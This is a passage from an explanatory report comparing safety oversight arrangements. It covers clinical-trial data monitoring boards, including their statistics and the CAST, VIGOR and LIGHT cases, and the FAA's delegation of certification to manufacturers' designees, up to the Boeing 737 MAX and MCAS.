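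Neither version is binding. FDA regulations require a board only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent. For other trials, the FDA strongly recommends one if patients are at risk of death or serious illness, but most trials don't need one. For example, a two-week trial of a headache pill would probably end before a board could meet.

### How a board works

A board works under a charter. Either the sponsor or the board drafts it, and the other accepts it. The charter lists the questions the board must answer, the recommendations it can make, when it meets and who may see which results. Ideally everyone agrees to it before the first patient enrols, and the FDA can ask to see it at that stage. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance says a board should not redesign a trial after seeing its results by treatment group.

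The sponsor usually appoints the board's members, sometimes through a steering committee that runs the trial. A board can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. A high-risk trial may add an ethicist, and some boards include a person with the disease or a close relative of one. Experience on earlier boards matters, especially for the chair.

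Under the conflict-of-interest rules, board members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee for serving, and the 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve either, because knowing the early results might change whom they enrol. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. Sponsors who applied these rules too rigidly would exclude many of the researchers who know most about the disease, because most of those researchers have worked with companies in the field.

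Someone also has to prepare the results for the board. The statistician who designed the trial knows it best but often helps manage it, and would bring knowledge of the results into meetings about changing the trial. The FDA prefers an outside statistician who has no part in those meetings but has enough time and data to understand the trial. *The Role of SDAC in Health Model* (2019) describes a common arrangement in industry trials, in which one centre manages the data and a separate one analyses them for the board. The FDA acknowledges that an outside statistician hired by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

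Board meetings usually have two parts, and sometimes a third:

| Session | Who attends | What they discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The board, the sponsor, investigators and sometimes FDA staff | Enrolment, drop-outs, data quality and news from other trials |
| Closed | The board and the statistician who prepared the analysis | Results by treatment group |
| Executive, if needed | Voting members, perhaps with a secretary | Anything they prefer to discuss alone |

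In the open session, the board can question the people who know the trial best without showing them the results. The sponsor might explain that a faulty instrument has made one set of measurements unreliable.

Some boards see the groups labelled only as A and B, which is meant to keep them objective. *Stopping the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study Early for Efficacy* describes a trial of a heart-failure drug that was known to cause breast growth in men and high potassium levels. Either side effect would have shown the board which group was taking the drug, so its reports labelled the groups X and Y for those two effects and A and B for most other results. Using different labels for different results makes it harder to weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, which is the board's most important job. The FDA recommends that boards have access to the real assignments.

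After the closed session, the board usually recommends that the trial continue unchanged. It can also recommend a lower dose, closer screening, a new warning to patients, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial. The sponsor decides whether to follow the recommendation. To keep the results confidential, the board gives the sponsor only the information needed for that decision.

### Less knowledge of the drug, more of the results

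While a trial is running, these rules leave the board knowing more than the sponsor about whether the drug is helping or harming patients, which is unusual for an outside reviewer. The sponsor's scientists still know much more about why they chose the molecule, how it behaved in animals and which side effects worried them. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has no comparable advantage, because the licensee can usually see whatever the inspector sees.

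The board can judge a treatment's safety with limited knowledge of its design because the researchers assigned patients at random. In a large trial, the two groups should be similar in age, illness and everything else except the treatment. If far more people die in the treated group, the board can conclude that the treatment is probably the cause without knowing how it kills. Few other safety reviewers have such a comparison. An equivalent board for AI training, for instance, would have no untreated group.

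This method is limited because the board depends on the trial's organisers to collect the right information, report it promptly and choose a useful comparison. The board also has to decide how large a difference must be to be unlikely to be due to chance.

### Setting the limits before the results arrive

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large in no more than 5% of trials. That figure applies only if they look at the results once. If a board looks five times and stops the trial at the first significant difference, it has five chances to mistake a random difference for a real effect.

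If a board tests at the 5% level at each of several equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one false positive is about 8% with two looks, 11% with three, 13% with four and 14% with five. Five looks therefore nearly triple the intended 5% rate. The probability for five looks would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if they were independent, but each look includes all the earlier results.

Statisticians express a difference between groups as a z-score, which is the difference divided by the typical size of differences due to chance. For two groups of equal size in which only a small share of patients die, a good approximation is:

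z = (deaths on placebo − deaths on drug) ÷ √(total deaths)

If the drug has no effect, a single look gives a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. To allow for more looks, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a limit on z that starts very high and falls as the trial goes on. For five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, the limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

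Imagine a trial in which the board looks at the results after every 50 deaths:

| Look | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | z | Unadjusted limit | O'Brien-Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 58 | 42 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 90 | 60 | 2.45 | 1.96 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 118 | 82 | 2.55 | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| 5 | Not reached | Not reached | – | 1.96 | 2.04 |

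A board that used 1.96 every time would stop this trial at the first look and announce that the drug saves lives, although the difference is no longer significant by the second look. Under the O'Brien-Fleming limits, the board continues until the fourth look. It would stop at the first only for a split as extreme as 42 deaths on placebo and 8 on the drug. The last limit is only slightly above 1.96, so a trial that runs to its planned end loses little by allowing for early looks.

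This caution can harm people in the trial. Between the first and fourth looks, another 86 people on placebo and 64 on the drug died. If the drug works, stopping at the first look might have saved some of those on placebo. But if it doesn't work and the board stops the trial too soon, doctors may give a useless drug to far more people than were in the trial.

Boards generally require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. They may also stop it for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it continues. The limits are guides, and the FDA expects a board to use its judgement if, for example, a drug's results cross the limit for benefit while a worrying side effect is emerging. Stopping for benefit before the results cross the limit is riskier, because the planned false-positive rate no longer holds.

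*Early methodological developments for clinical trials* traces research on these statistical methods partly to the Greenberg Report's call for regular reviews. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy describe an early use in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial*. The trial compared the heart drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack, and it ended nine months early because the drug clearly reduced deaths. The board considered several of the new methods and what the consent form had told the patients.

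### A heart drug that killed patients

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are about four times as likely to die as those who don't. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress these beats, assuming this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government institute, sponsored the trial and planned to enrol 4,400 patients.

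The board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the investigators had designed the trial to test only for benefit. The board asked for stronger evidence before anyone claimed a benefit, and added an advisory limit for harm, which nobody expected to need.

In September 1988, the board saw its first results, with the two groups labeled only Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y, which was the active treatment. The members didn't ask which group was which. They decided that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, were too few to act on, and agreed to meet again in six months.

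The next warning came in late January 1989, when the centre that handled the data, which was reviewing the results every month, told the institute that the difference had grown. Institute staff saw the results by treatment on 13 February, and the board learned them in a conference call on 2 March. The board asked the centre to check the treatment codes and had the clinics search for deaths they hadn't yet reported. In mid-April it met and recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that at the time 56 of the 730 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo.

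The sponsor acted quickly. The two drugs were already on the market, and manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them. The FDA and the manufacturers urged doctors to limit the drugs to patients with immediately life-threatening heart rhythms. Many doctors were angry that their patients had read the news before the doctors did. But the institute and the FDA believed that telling doctors first would have taken months, and that patients might have died because of the delay.

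CAST is strong evidence that an outside board can reach an unwelcome conclusion and change medical practice, but the board made its task harder by not asking for the treatment codes in September. DeMets and Friedman acknowledge that the reported deaths had crossed the board's own limit for harm, but add that the count was incomplete. Including the deaths that clinics had not yet reported, the count would have been 10 against 22, which was worrying but did not cross the limit. If the board had stopped the trial on the first count, its evidence would have weakened within weeks.

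The trial continued with moricizine as its only active drug. In the original design, every patient first took an active drug for a short period to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, so nobody could tell whether that first exposure was dangerous. The new design gave half the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. By July 1991, 15 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in this early period, compared with 3 on placebo. The chance that the main part of the trial would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, and the board recommended stopping the trial.

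The CAST board had an advantage over many others because the trial's sponsor had no drug to sell, so a finding of harm did not threaten its income. For the same reason, it mattered less that institute staff saw the results before the board did, which would have been a serious breach in a company's trial.

### A board chair with shares in the sponsor

Merck ran the VIGOR trial from January 1999 to March 2000 to show that its own painkiller, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds than an older one, naproxen. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and about half took each drug.

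In November 1999 the board learned that 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The difference has a z-score of about 3.5 by the formula above. The board noted it but let the trial continue. In December the risk on rofecoxib was still about twice as high, and the members again did not recommend stopping. The trial had no plan for analysing the heart results, and they asked Merck to prepare one.

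The board had reasonable grounds for continuing the trial. Boards compare many kinds of side effect, and some will differ by chance. More importantly, VIGOR had no placebo group. If naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does, patients on rofecoxib would have more heart attacks than those on naproxen even if rofecoxib were harmless. The event counts could not show whether this was the explanation, so the members had to rely on what they knew about the two drugs. But the explanation mattered less for the patients, since those on rofecoxib were having more heart problems either way.

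The chair's finances made the decision harder to trust. Documents from later lawsuits against Merck showed that he and his wife owned about $70,000 of its stock, and that Merck gave him a two-year consulting contract about two weeks before the trial ended. The chair lacked what auditors call independence in appearance, and his ties would go against the FDA's current advice, but they don't prove that money influenced the board.

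The results published in November 2000 confirmed that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. They also showed 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a difference the paper attributed to a protective effect of naproxen. Three more heart attacks, all on rofecoxib, happened after the cut-off date for heart events, which was about a month earlier than the one for stomach events.

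Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after the board of another trial recommended stopping that trial. It compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people who had had growths in the bowel. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. The difference was smaller than the one the VIGOR board had seen, but it could not be attributed to naproxen because the comparison group took a placebo.

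### What a leak did to the LIGHT trial

Orexigen, a small drug company, wanted to sell a weight-loss pill called Contrave. The FDA worried that the pill might harm the heart, so it required a large trial before approval. The LIGHT trial enrolled about 8,900 overweight and obese people at increased risk of heart disease. The plan called for an early analysis after a quarter of the expected cardiovascular events had occurred. If that analysis ruled out a doubling of the risk, the FDA could approve the drug. The trial would then continue, with its results still confidential, to rule out a smaller increase.

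The early analysis counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease on placebo and 35 on the drug. A few people at Orexigen needed these results to apply for approval, but more than 100 people eventually learned them. When the FDA approved Contrave in September 2014, it required a new heart trial because the company had shared the results so widely. In March 2015, Orexigen made the results public by disclosing a patent based on them, and its share price jumped.

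The count of 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo looked to investors like evidence that the pill protected the heart. The z-score was about 2.5, which would be significant in a trial with a single analysis. But this analysis came at a quarter of the expected events, when the O'Brien-Fleming limit for significance would be about 4. By the next analysis, at half the expected events, the drug group had 55 new events and the placebo group had 43. This brought the totals to 90 and 102, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

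By then the leak had damaged the trial. Patients who believed the pill protected them might have behaved differently, and those who suspected they were on placebo had a reason to leave. The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and Orexigen agreed in May 2015. The FDA's question about a smaller increase in risk remained unanswered. A board cannot prevent such a leak once people at the company have the results, so an arrangement that gives a company early access for one purpose needs strict limits on who receives the results.

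### A board that complained to the government

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial of about 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases of illness up to 17 February. That night, the trial's board wrote to the company and to the government bodies supporting the trial. The board had seen more recent data suggesting the vaccine was 69% to 74% effective, and it objected that the company had chosen the more flattering figure.

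Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the board's concern public. Two days later AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis of 190 cases, which put the figure at 76%.

The new figure differed from the old one by only three percentage points, and some scientists thought this was too little to justify the harm a public quarrel would do to confidence in the vaccine. The board had found no safety problem. The company still corrected its claim within three days, partly because the board's members could complain to someone other than AstraZeneca. The government institute had set up the board, which also oversaw trials of other companies' COVID-19 vaccines, whereas the VIGOR board had reported to Merck.

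### When the sponsor chooses the board and can ignore it

A company's trial board looks weak by the standards auditors use, because the sponsor selects the members, pays them and decides what to do with their advice. The FDA's 2006 guidance states that such boards are rarely, if ever, entirely independent. The 2024 draft omits that statement but still lets sponsors appoint and pay members.

Defenders of the system can reply that a sponsor needs people who understand the disease, and that there are not many of them. Most members have other jobs, so one trial's fee is unlikely to be much of their income. Rules set in advance also restrict a friendly board, because a harmful trend is harder to overlook when the charter sets a limit for it, and the FDA can ask for the minutes and the data after the trial. These replies have some merit, but the VIGOR board had no such limit for heart problems,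 and minutes that the FDA reads after a trial cannot protect the patients who were in it. A sponsor can also favour people who caused no trouble on earlier boards. Disclosure alone seems a weak remedy, since experiments in other industries suggest that reviewers report differently when the company they review doesn't choose or pay them.

A better defence of the advisory role is that a board that ran the trial would have to judge its own decisions, and that the sponsor may know about other studies of the drug that bear on whether to stop. The sponsor also cannot simply ignore a warning. If the board reports an excess of serious, unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate, and must tell the FDA if the drug may well be the cause. The FDA can then halt the trial. The ethics committees that oversee research at each hospital can also act on a board's recommendation, if they hear of it.

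In each case, though, the information normally passes through the sponsor. The sponsor judges whether the drug may have caused the harm, and the FDA recommends but does not require that it be told of every safety recommendation. The AstraZeneca case suggests a modest fix: let the board send its warnings to the regulator and the sponsor at the same time. The sponsor would still make the decision, but it would be harder to conceal the advice. The FDA's draft takes a small step in this direction by recommending that charters include a procedure for telling the agency when a sponsor removes a member or disbands a board, and why.

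## Letting aircraft makers' engineers approve designs for the FAA

Resident inspectors and trial board members come from outside the company they watch, but many of the FAA's designees are engineers who work for a manufacturer and approve parts of its designs on the government's behalf. They know the product far better than a resident inspector knows a reactor's design, but they depend on the manufacturer for their income.

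### Why the FAA can't make every finding itself

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA, which confirms that the design meets minimum safety standards. *Aircraft Certification* (Mead, 1993) describes a process that usually takes about five years. The manufacturer gives the FAA detailed plans, drawings, analyses and test reports, and builds a prototype for tests on the ground and in the air. For each safety rule that applies, someone has to make a finding, which is a decision that the design complies.

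In 1993 the FAA had about 120 engineers and test pilots to certify new airliners. Boeing officials expected to submit twice as many test reports and analyses for the 777 as they had for the 747-400 a few years earlier. They also estimated that certifying a new design took up to five times as much work as in the late 1950s. The same FAA staff monitored aircraft already in service and helped write new rules, and the agency ranked both jobs above certifying new designs.

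A bigger budget would help the FAA handle the volume of work, but it wouldn't give its staff the familiarity with each design that Downer thinks they lack. The FAA therefore leaves most findings to designees, who handled 95% of the certification activities for the 747-400. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

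These percentages are less alarming than they look, because they count a fire test on a piece of cabin lining the same as an analysis of the flight controls. The FAA could delegate 95% of the activities and still handle the ones most critical to safety itself, and whether it does so matters more than the percentage.

### From individual engineers to whole companies

The federal government has used private individuals to examine and test aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor set up a programme of designated engineering representatives (DERs), who could approve design data on its behalf. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the FAA, included the power to delegate. That power is now in section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the US Code, which lets the agency delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate to a qualified private person,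 which under FAA regulations can be a company.

Some companies held delegated powers long before ODA. In the 1950s the government began letting makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers approve their own products, and later programmes covered alterations and repairs. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced these programmes with a single one, expanded the kinds of work a company could do, and dropped the requirement that the company already hold an FAA certificate. The FAA began taking applications in November 2006 and allowed three years for the old programmes to close.

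The FAA has always kept some powers. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004), FAA policy did not let designees make rules, take enforcement action against manufacturers and airlines, or issue type certificates for aircraft.

### One finding, from plan to approval

A thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. If one opens in flight, the pilots may lose control. FAA rules require the manufacturer to show, by analysis or tests, that the aircraft could still fly and land safely.

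The manufacturer first writes a certification plan, which lists the rules that apply and explains how the manufacturer intends to show that the design meets each one. For the reverser, it might propose flight tests at moderate speeds, wind-tunnel tests at higher speeds, and calculations for conditions too dangerous to fly in.

FAA staff then decide whether to keep the finding or delegate it. Under the policy GAO describes, they consider the risk of delegating, the industry's experience with the task, and whether settled standards and procedures exist for it. The finding is a good candidate for delegation if the thrust reverser and the wing are both familiar, but the FAA should keep it if the reverser is unusual. The agency can also later delegate a finding it first kept, as it did several times on the 737 MAX.

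If the FAA delegates the finding, the manufacturer's engineers run the tests and write up the results, and a designee reviews them. The engineers have to *show* that the design complies, and the designee, acting for the FAA, has to *find* that it does. A good designee would ask whether the tests covered the highest speed at which the reverser could open, and what pilot reaction time the engineers used in their calculations. The designee can ask for more evidence or refuse to approve the design. If the evidence is good enough, the designee signs the approval and the company files the supporting data.

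The FAA reviews some of this work, giving more attention to higher risks, and then issues the type certificate itself. The ODA regulation, in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), bars a company's designees from issuing an approval until the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. It also lets the FAA inspect the company's facilities and records at any time and for any reason. If the reverser causes trouble in service, the company must report any condition that could make the aircraft unsafe.

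In May 1991 a thrust reverser opened in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and the crash killed 223 people. Thai investigators concluded that nobody had used flight and wind-tunnel tests to verify what would happen if a reverser opened at high speed. The American investigator who assisted them told GAO he thought the FAA had added little value in this case. An FAA engineer might have missed the gap too. But an outsider who knew something about reversers, without having designed this one, could have asked whether the tests covered the most dangerous speeds.

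### What ODA changed

Before Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), most engineering designees held individual appointments as Designated Engineering Representatives (DERs). A company DER is an employee who approves the employer's designs, while a consultant DER works independently for a fee. The FAA expected many company DERs at large manufacturers to give up their individual status and join an ODA unit, the group of employees who carry out a company's delegated work. It did not expect the number of consultants to fall much.

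The table compares the three positions under the 2005 rule, before Congress tightened the system in response to the 737 MAX crashes.

| | Company DER | Consultant DER | ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the designee? | The FAA | The FAA | The company, at first with FAA review |
| To whom does the designee report? | An FAA specialist for delegated work, a company manager for other work | An FAA specialist | The company's ODA managers, whom an FAA team oversees |
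| How often does the designee speak to FAA engineers? | Regularly | Regularly | Less often, and at Boeing mostly through managers and advisers |
| Who can remove the designee? | The FAA | The FAA | The company, although the FAA can suspend or end its whole authorisation |
| Who pays? | The employer | The client | The employer |

An FAA panel checked the experience and qualifications of each candidate for designated engineering representative (DER), and the agency made the appointment, usually for one year. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company with a good record could appoint its own people with little FAA involvement. It sent the FAA their names, and the agency could object before the company fully evaluated them. The FAA expected that experienced companies might eventually make appointments without this review. Boeing and Piper Aircraft wanted that from the start,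 arguing that checking individuals made no sense if the FAA was now overseeing a company's whole system.

The FAA did not regard unit members as its own appointees, but they acted in its name. A designee doing delegated work is legally separate from and independent of the employer. To protect this independence, the regulation requires the company to give unit members enough authority and to shield them from interference and conflicting duties. The company is therefore responsible for preventing interference, even though it has the most reason to interfere.

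DERs dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA, and the agency's staff had to watch each of them work at least once a year. Under ODA, the FAA mainly checked the company. AINonline's *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015) describes supervision that relied largely on an annual checklist and an audit every two years. At Boeing, communication between unit members and the FAA's technical experts went through managers and advisers, partly to reduce the number of questions those experts had to answer. This saved time, but a designee might also use a direct call to an FAA engineer to mention a doubt that isn't serious enough for a formal report.

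The change in who could remove a designee was probably just as important. The House committee quotes a former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems and recalled that, as DERs, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make decisions as the FAA would. The FAA can still end an individual designation for any reason, although AOPA's *FAA updates policy on designee termination* reports that a panel now reviews the case first. The agency's strongest penalty against an ODA company is to withdraw its whole authorisation. Withdrawing a large manufacturer's authorisation would disrupt work on many aircraft, so the penalty is hard to use over one bad finding.

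Consultants kept their direct link to the FAA, although they arguably needed it less than employees, who may lose their careers if they upset the company. A consultant with several clients can keep working after losing one. Consultants are still open to pressure, because a client can hire someone more lenient next time.

Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the proposed rule, 14 opposed it and 11 supported it. Some critics expected the FAA's oversight to become less technical. The agency replied that ODA was not self-certification and would free its staff for more critical work. It also said that delegated companies' approvals were as good as its own and that it already managed such companies successfully.

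The FAA had less evidence for this than it implied in its reply. GAO had reported a year earlier that the agency's certification service had assessed five of its six designee programmes between 1997 and 2000. It had not assessed the programme, dating from the 1950s, under which manufacturers approved their own products. That programme covered only six organisations, but it was the closest precedent for giving an aircraft maker ODA powers.

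### What delegation does well

The best argument for designees is that they work at the manufacturer, where the expertise is. An engineer who has spent years on thrust reversers can spot a doubtful assumption in a test report and raise it while the design is still easy to change. Mead concluded that certification generally produced safe airliners, largely because of the manufacturers' efforts and expertise.

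This argument works only if the designee knows the particular aircraft. In 1998 Swissair Flight 111 caught fire and crashed, killing 229 people. Canadian investigators suspected that an entertainment system had contributed to the fire. A company that had not built the aircraft had approved the system's installation under delegated powers. The investigators concluded that the FAA's programme had not ensured that the company's staff knew the aircraft well enough to judge how the system would fit into it.

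Speed is another advantage. Boeing officials told GAO that designees shortened certification and let the company use its resources more flexibly. Manufacturers benefit most, but passengers also gain when a safer part doesn't have to wait for an FAA engineer to approve it. GAO asked 62 experts, including designees, FAA staff, academics and people from industry, to rate the strengths of the designee programmes. They rated the extra resources for the FAA first and faster approvals second, ahead of additional expertise.

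Efficiency is still a reason to use ODA. The FAA issued new ODA procedures in October 2025. NATA, an aviation trade association, says in *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) that the procedures will eventually reduce the number of individual designees because organisations are easier to manage.

Defenders can also point to the safety record. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, when designees did most of the certification work. Mead gives older figures, for 1983 to 1992, on accidents that damaged airliners beyond economic repair. Of the 122 whose cause was identified, investigators attributed 84 to the flight crew and only 16 to a failure of the aircraft's design, systems or structure.

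The record is good evidence that flying can be very safe with delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation catches design faults, because better training, maintenance and air traffic control also made flying safer. Statistics on American airlines also leave out accidents involving American-built aircraft flown by foreign airlines, including the 767 crash in Thailand and both 737 MAX crashes. Some accidents that investigators blame on pilots might not have happened in a better-designed cockpit.

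Other countries delegate too. Canada expanded its use of delegated organisations in the late 1980s, and its officials told GAO that standardised oversight and frequent audits were important to making this work. European regulators approve whole design organisations. Delegation is common because every regulator is short of people and knowledge. That shortage makes delegation hard to avoid, but it doesn't mean any particular version is safe.

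### Divided loyalty

A designee who refuses to approve a design may delay colleagues' work and cost the employer money, and the employer decides the designee's salary and promotion. Even after Boeing reorganised its ODA unit to protect members from their managers, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found that the company could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decides who is furloughed first.

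Officials had signs of this problem before the 737 MAX crashes. The House committee quotes a 2011 finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that ODA had "significantly reduced FAA's role in approving individuals". In 2015 the FAA settled a series of enforcement cases with Boeing on terms that barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA programme from advocating for the company. The FAA probably would not have needed that term if legal independence had been enough.

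GAO's 2004 review is more reassuring, since it found no systematic safety problems caused by the FAA's uneven supervision of designees. But it also found that the FAA had evaluated only six of its 18 designee programmes in seven years and kept incomplete records of their performance, so some problems could easily have escaped notice.

### A regulator that forgets how to do the work

In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. The transportation secretary asked a committee under the National Academy of Sciences to examine how the FAA certified aircraft. The committee reported in 1980 that delegation was sound, but that the FAA's staff were falling so far behind the manufacturers' engineers that their oversight was becoming superficial.

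In *Improving Aircraft Safety*, the National Academies committee still saw some value in a less expert reviewer. Having to explain their design to FAA staff step by step helped company engineers notice anything important they had overlooked. The committee called this useful but insufficient, and thought the FAA also needed people who could judge the engineers' answers.

Over the next decade the FAA dealt with more complex aircraft mostly by delegating more. It delegated an estimated 70% to 75% of certification activities in the early 1980s, and 95% of those for the 747-400 at the end of the decade. From 1980 to 1992 the number of designees working on new airliners rose from 299 to 1,287, while the FAA's own engineers and test pilots increased from 89 to 117.

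FAA policy was to delegate familiar work and concentrate on what was new, but on the 747-400 the agency also delegated work because it was unfamiliar. An internal study found that FAA engineers did not understand the plane's flight management system, which handles navigation and monitors other systems, so they left approval of the entire system to Boeing's designees. They also delegated key analyses of ten other systems, including the brakes, that the agency had kept for itself on earlier aircraft. Delegating the unfamiliar work also deprived FAA engineers of the chance to learn it.

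The FAA lost skill partly because of delegation, but also because of weak training and retention. Only one of the 12 engineers who certified aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles took a software course between 1990 and 1992. In one branch of the Seattle office, the share of engineers with at least six years of certification experience fell from 58% in 1987 to about 17% in 1993, partly because good engineers had to leave certification to be promoted. An agency could improve training and keep more of its good engineers without delegating less.

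The FAA had a small group of national specialists who might have made up for some of this. The agency had identified a need for 23 but had authority to hire only 11, and had filled eight of those posts. One specialist heard from someone in the industry that Boeing's proposed design for the 777 lacked "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the aircraft's skin from growing dangerously long. He intervened, and Boeing began to review its testing. The FAA engineer responsible had not consulted him because she believed there was no problem. His case is good evidence that a government expert can contribute even when the manufacturer knows far more about the aircraft overall. But his intervention depended heavily on luck, since he learned of the omission outside the formal process.

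GAO recommended that the FAA define the work its own staff must do on every certification and bring in the specialists early. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) records that the FAA issued guidance on both in 1995 and 1996. In an assessment finished in January 1995, the FAA concluded that it needed 18 specialists, and by July 1996 it had hired two more.

The problem returned under ODA. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) called for better training of FAA engineers and closer monitoring of the companies' designees. By the time of a second audit, by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), the programme had grown to about 80 authorisations. According to the House committee, the audit found that the problems FAA staff reported at ODA companies were often minor, such as paperwork errors, rather than faults that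 could disable a critical system. This is roughly what one would expect from an agency that has lost technical skill, because staff who no longer make technical findings can still check whether a form is complete.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to move more of the agency's effort from reviewing designs before certification to auditing companies afterwards. They doubted that an audit months or years later would find an unsafe feature, and warned that by then many aircraft might be carrying passengers and need expensive repairs. The unions had their members' jobs to protect, but their point about timing is hard to dispute.

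## How delegation weakened at Boeing, and the repairs that followed

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after regulators in China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

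In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) forced the nose down because of a faulty sensor. People at Boeing had noticed the software's main weaknesses years earlier, and some of them were designees who made findings for the FAA. What they knew might have prevented the crashes, but it didn't reach the officials who needed it.

### How MCAS worked

The MAX was a new version of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's and were positioned differently, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. To correct this, Boeing designed MCAS to lower the nose automatically by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail.

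The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its fuselage to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. It activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, it had the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the switches. The captain didn't mention this in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning. Boeing did not tell pilots in its operating manual that MCAS existed.

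Boeing had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Boeing recognised early that adding MCAS made the FAA more likely to require simulator training.

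### What Boeing's people knew and what reached the FAA

The House committee's Democratic staff pieced together much of the story from Boeing's own emails and documents.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation | The committee found no sign that anyone told the agency |
| June 2013 | Employees agree to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, and a designee supports the plan | The committee found no sign that the designee reported the plan |
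| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that makes MCAS more powerful at low speed | FAA test pilots know by the summer, but many other staff do not |
| June 2016 | A designee raises concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The designee does not tell the agency |
| August 2017 | Boeing learns that a sensor warning doesn't work on most MAX aircraft, and a designee accepts a three-year wait for the fix | Boeing does not acknowledge the problem until after the Lion Air crash |

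The 2012 test result was probably the most important piece of information. The test pilot found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. From 2015 to 2018, the result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on MCAS requirements, and at least four designees knew about it. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to give the FAA those documents.

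The 2013 plan affected how closely the FAA looked at MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", so Boeing described it as part of Speed Trim, a system already on the 737.

Boeing originally intended MCAS for extreme manoeuvres. The 2016 redesign extended it to lower speeds reached in normal flight and gave it more power over the stabiliser at those speeds. Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

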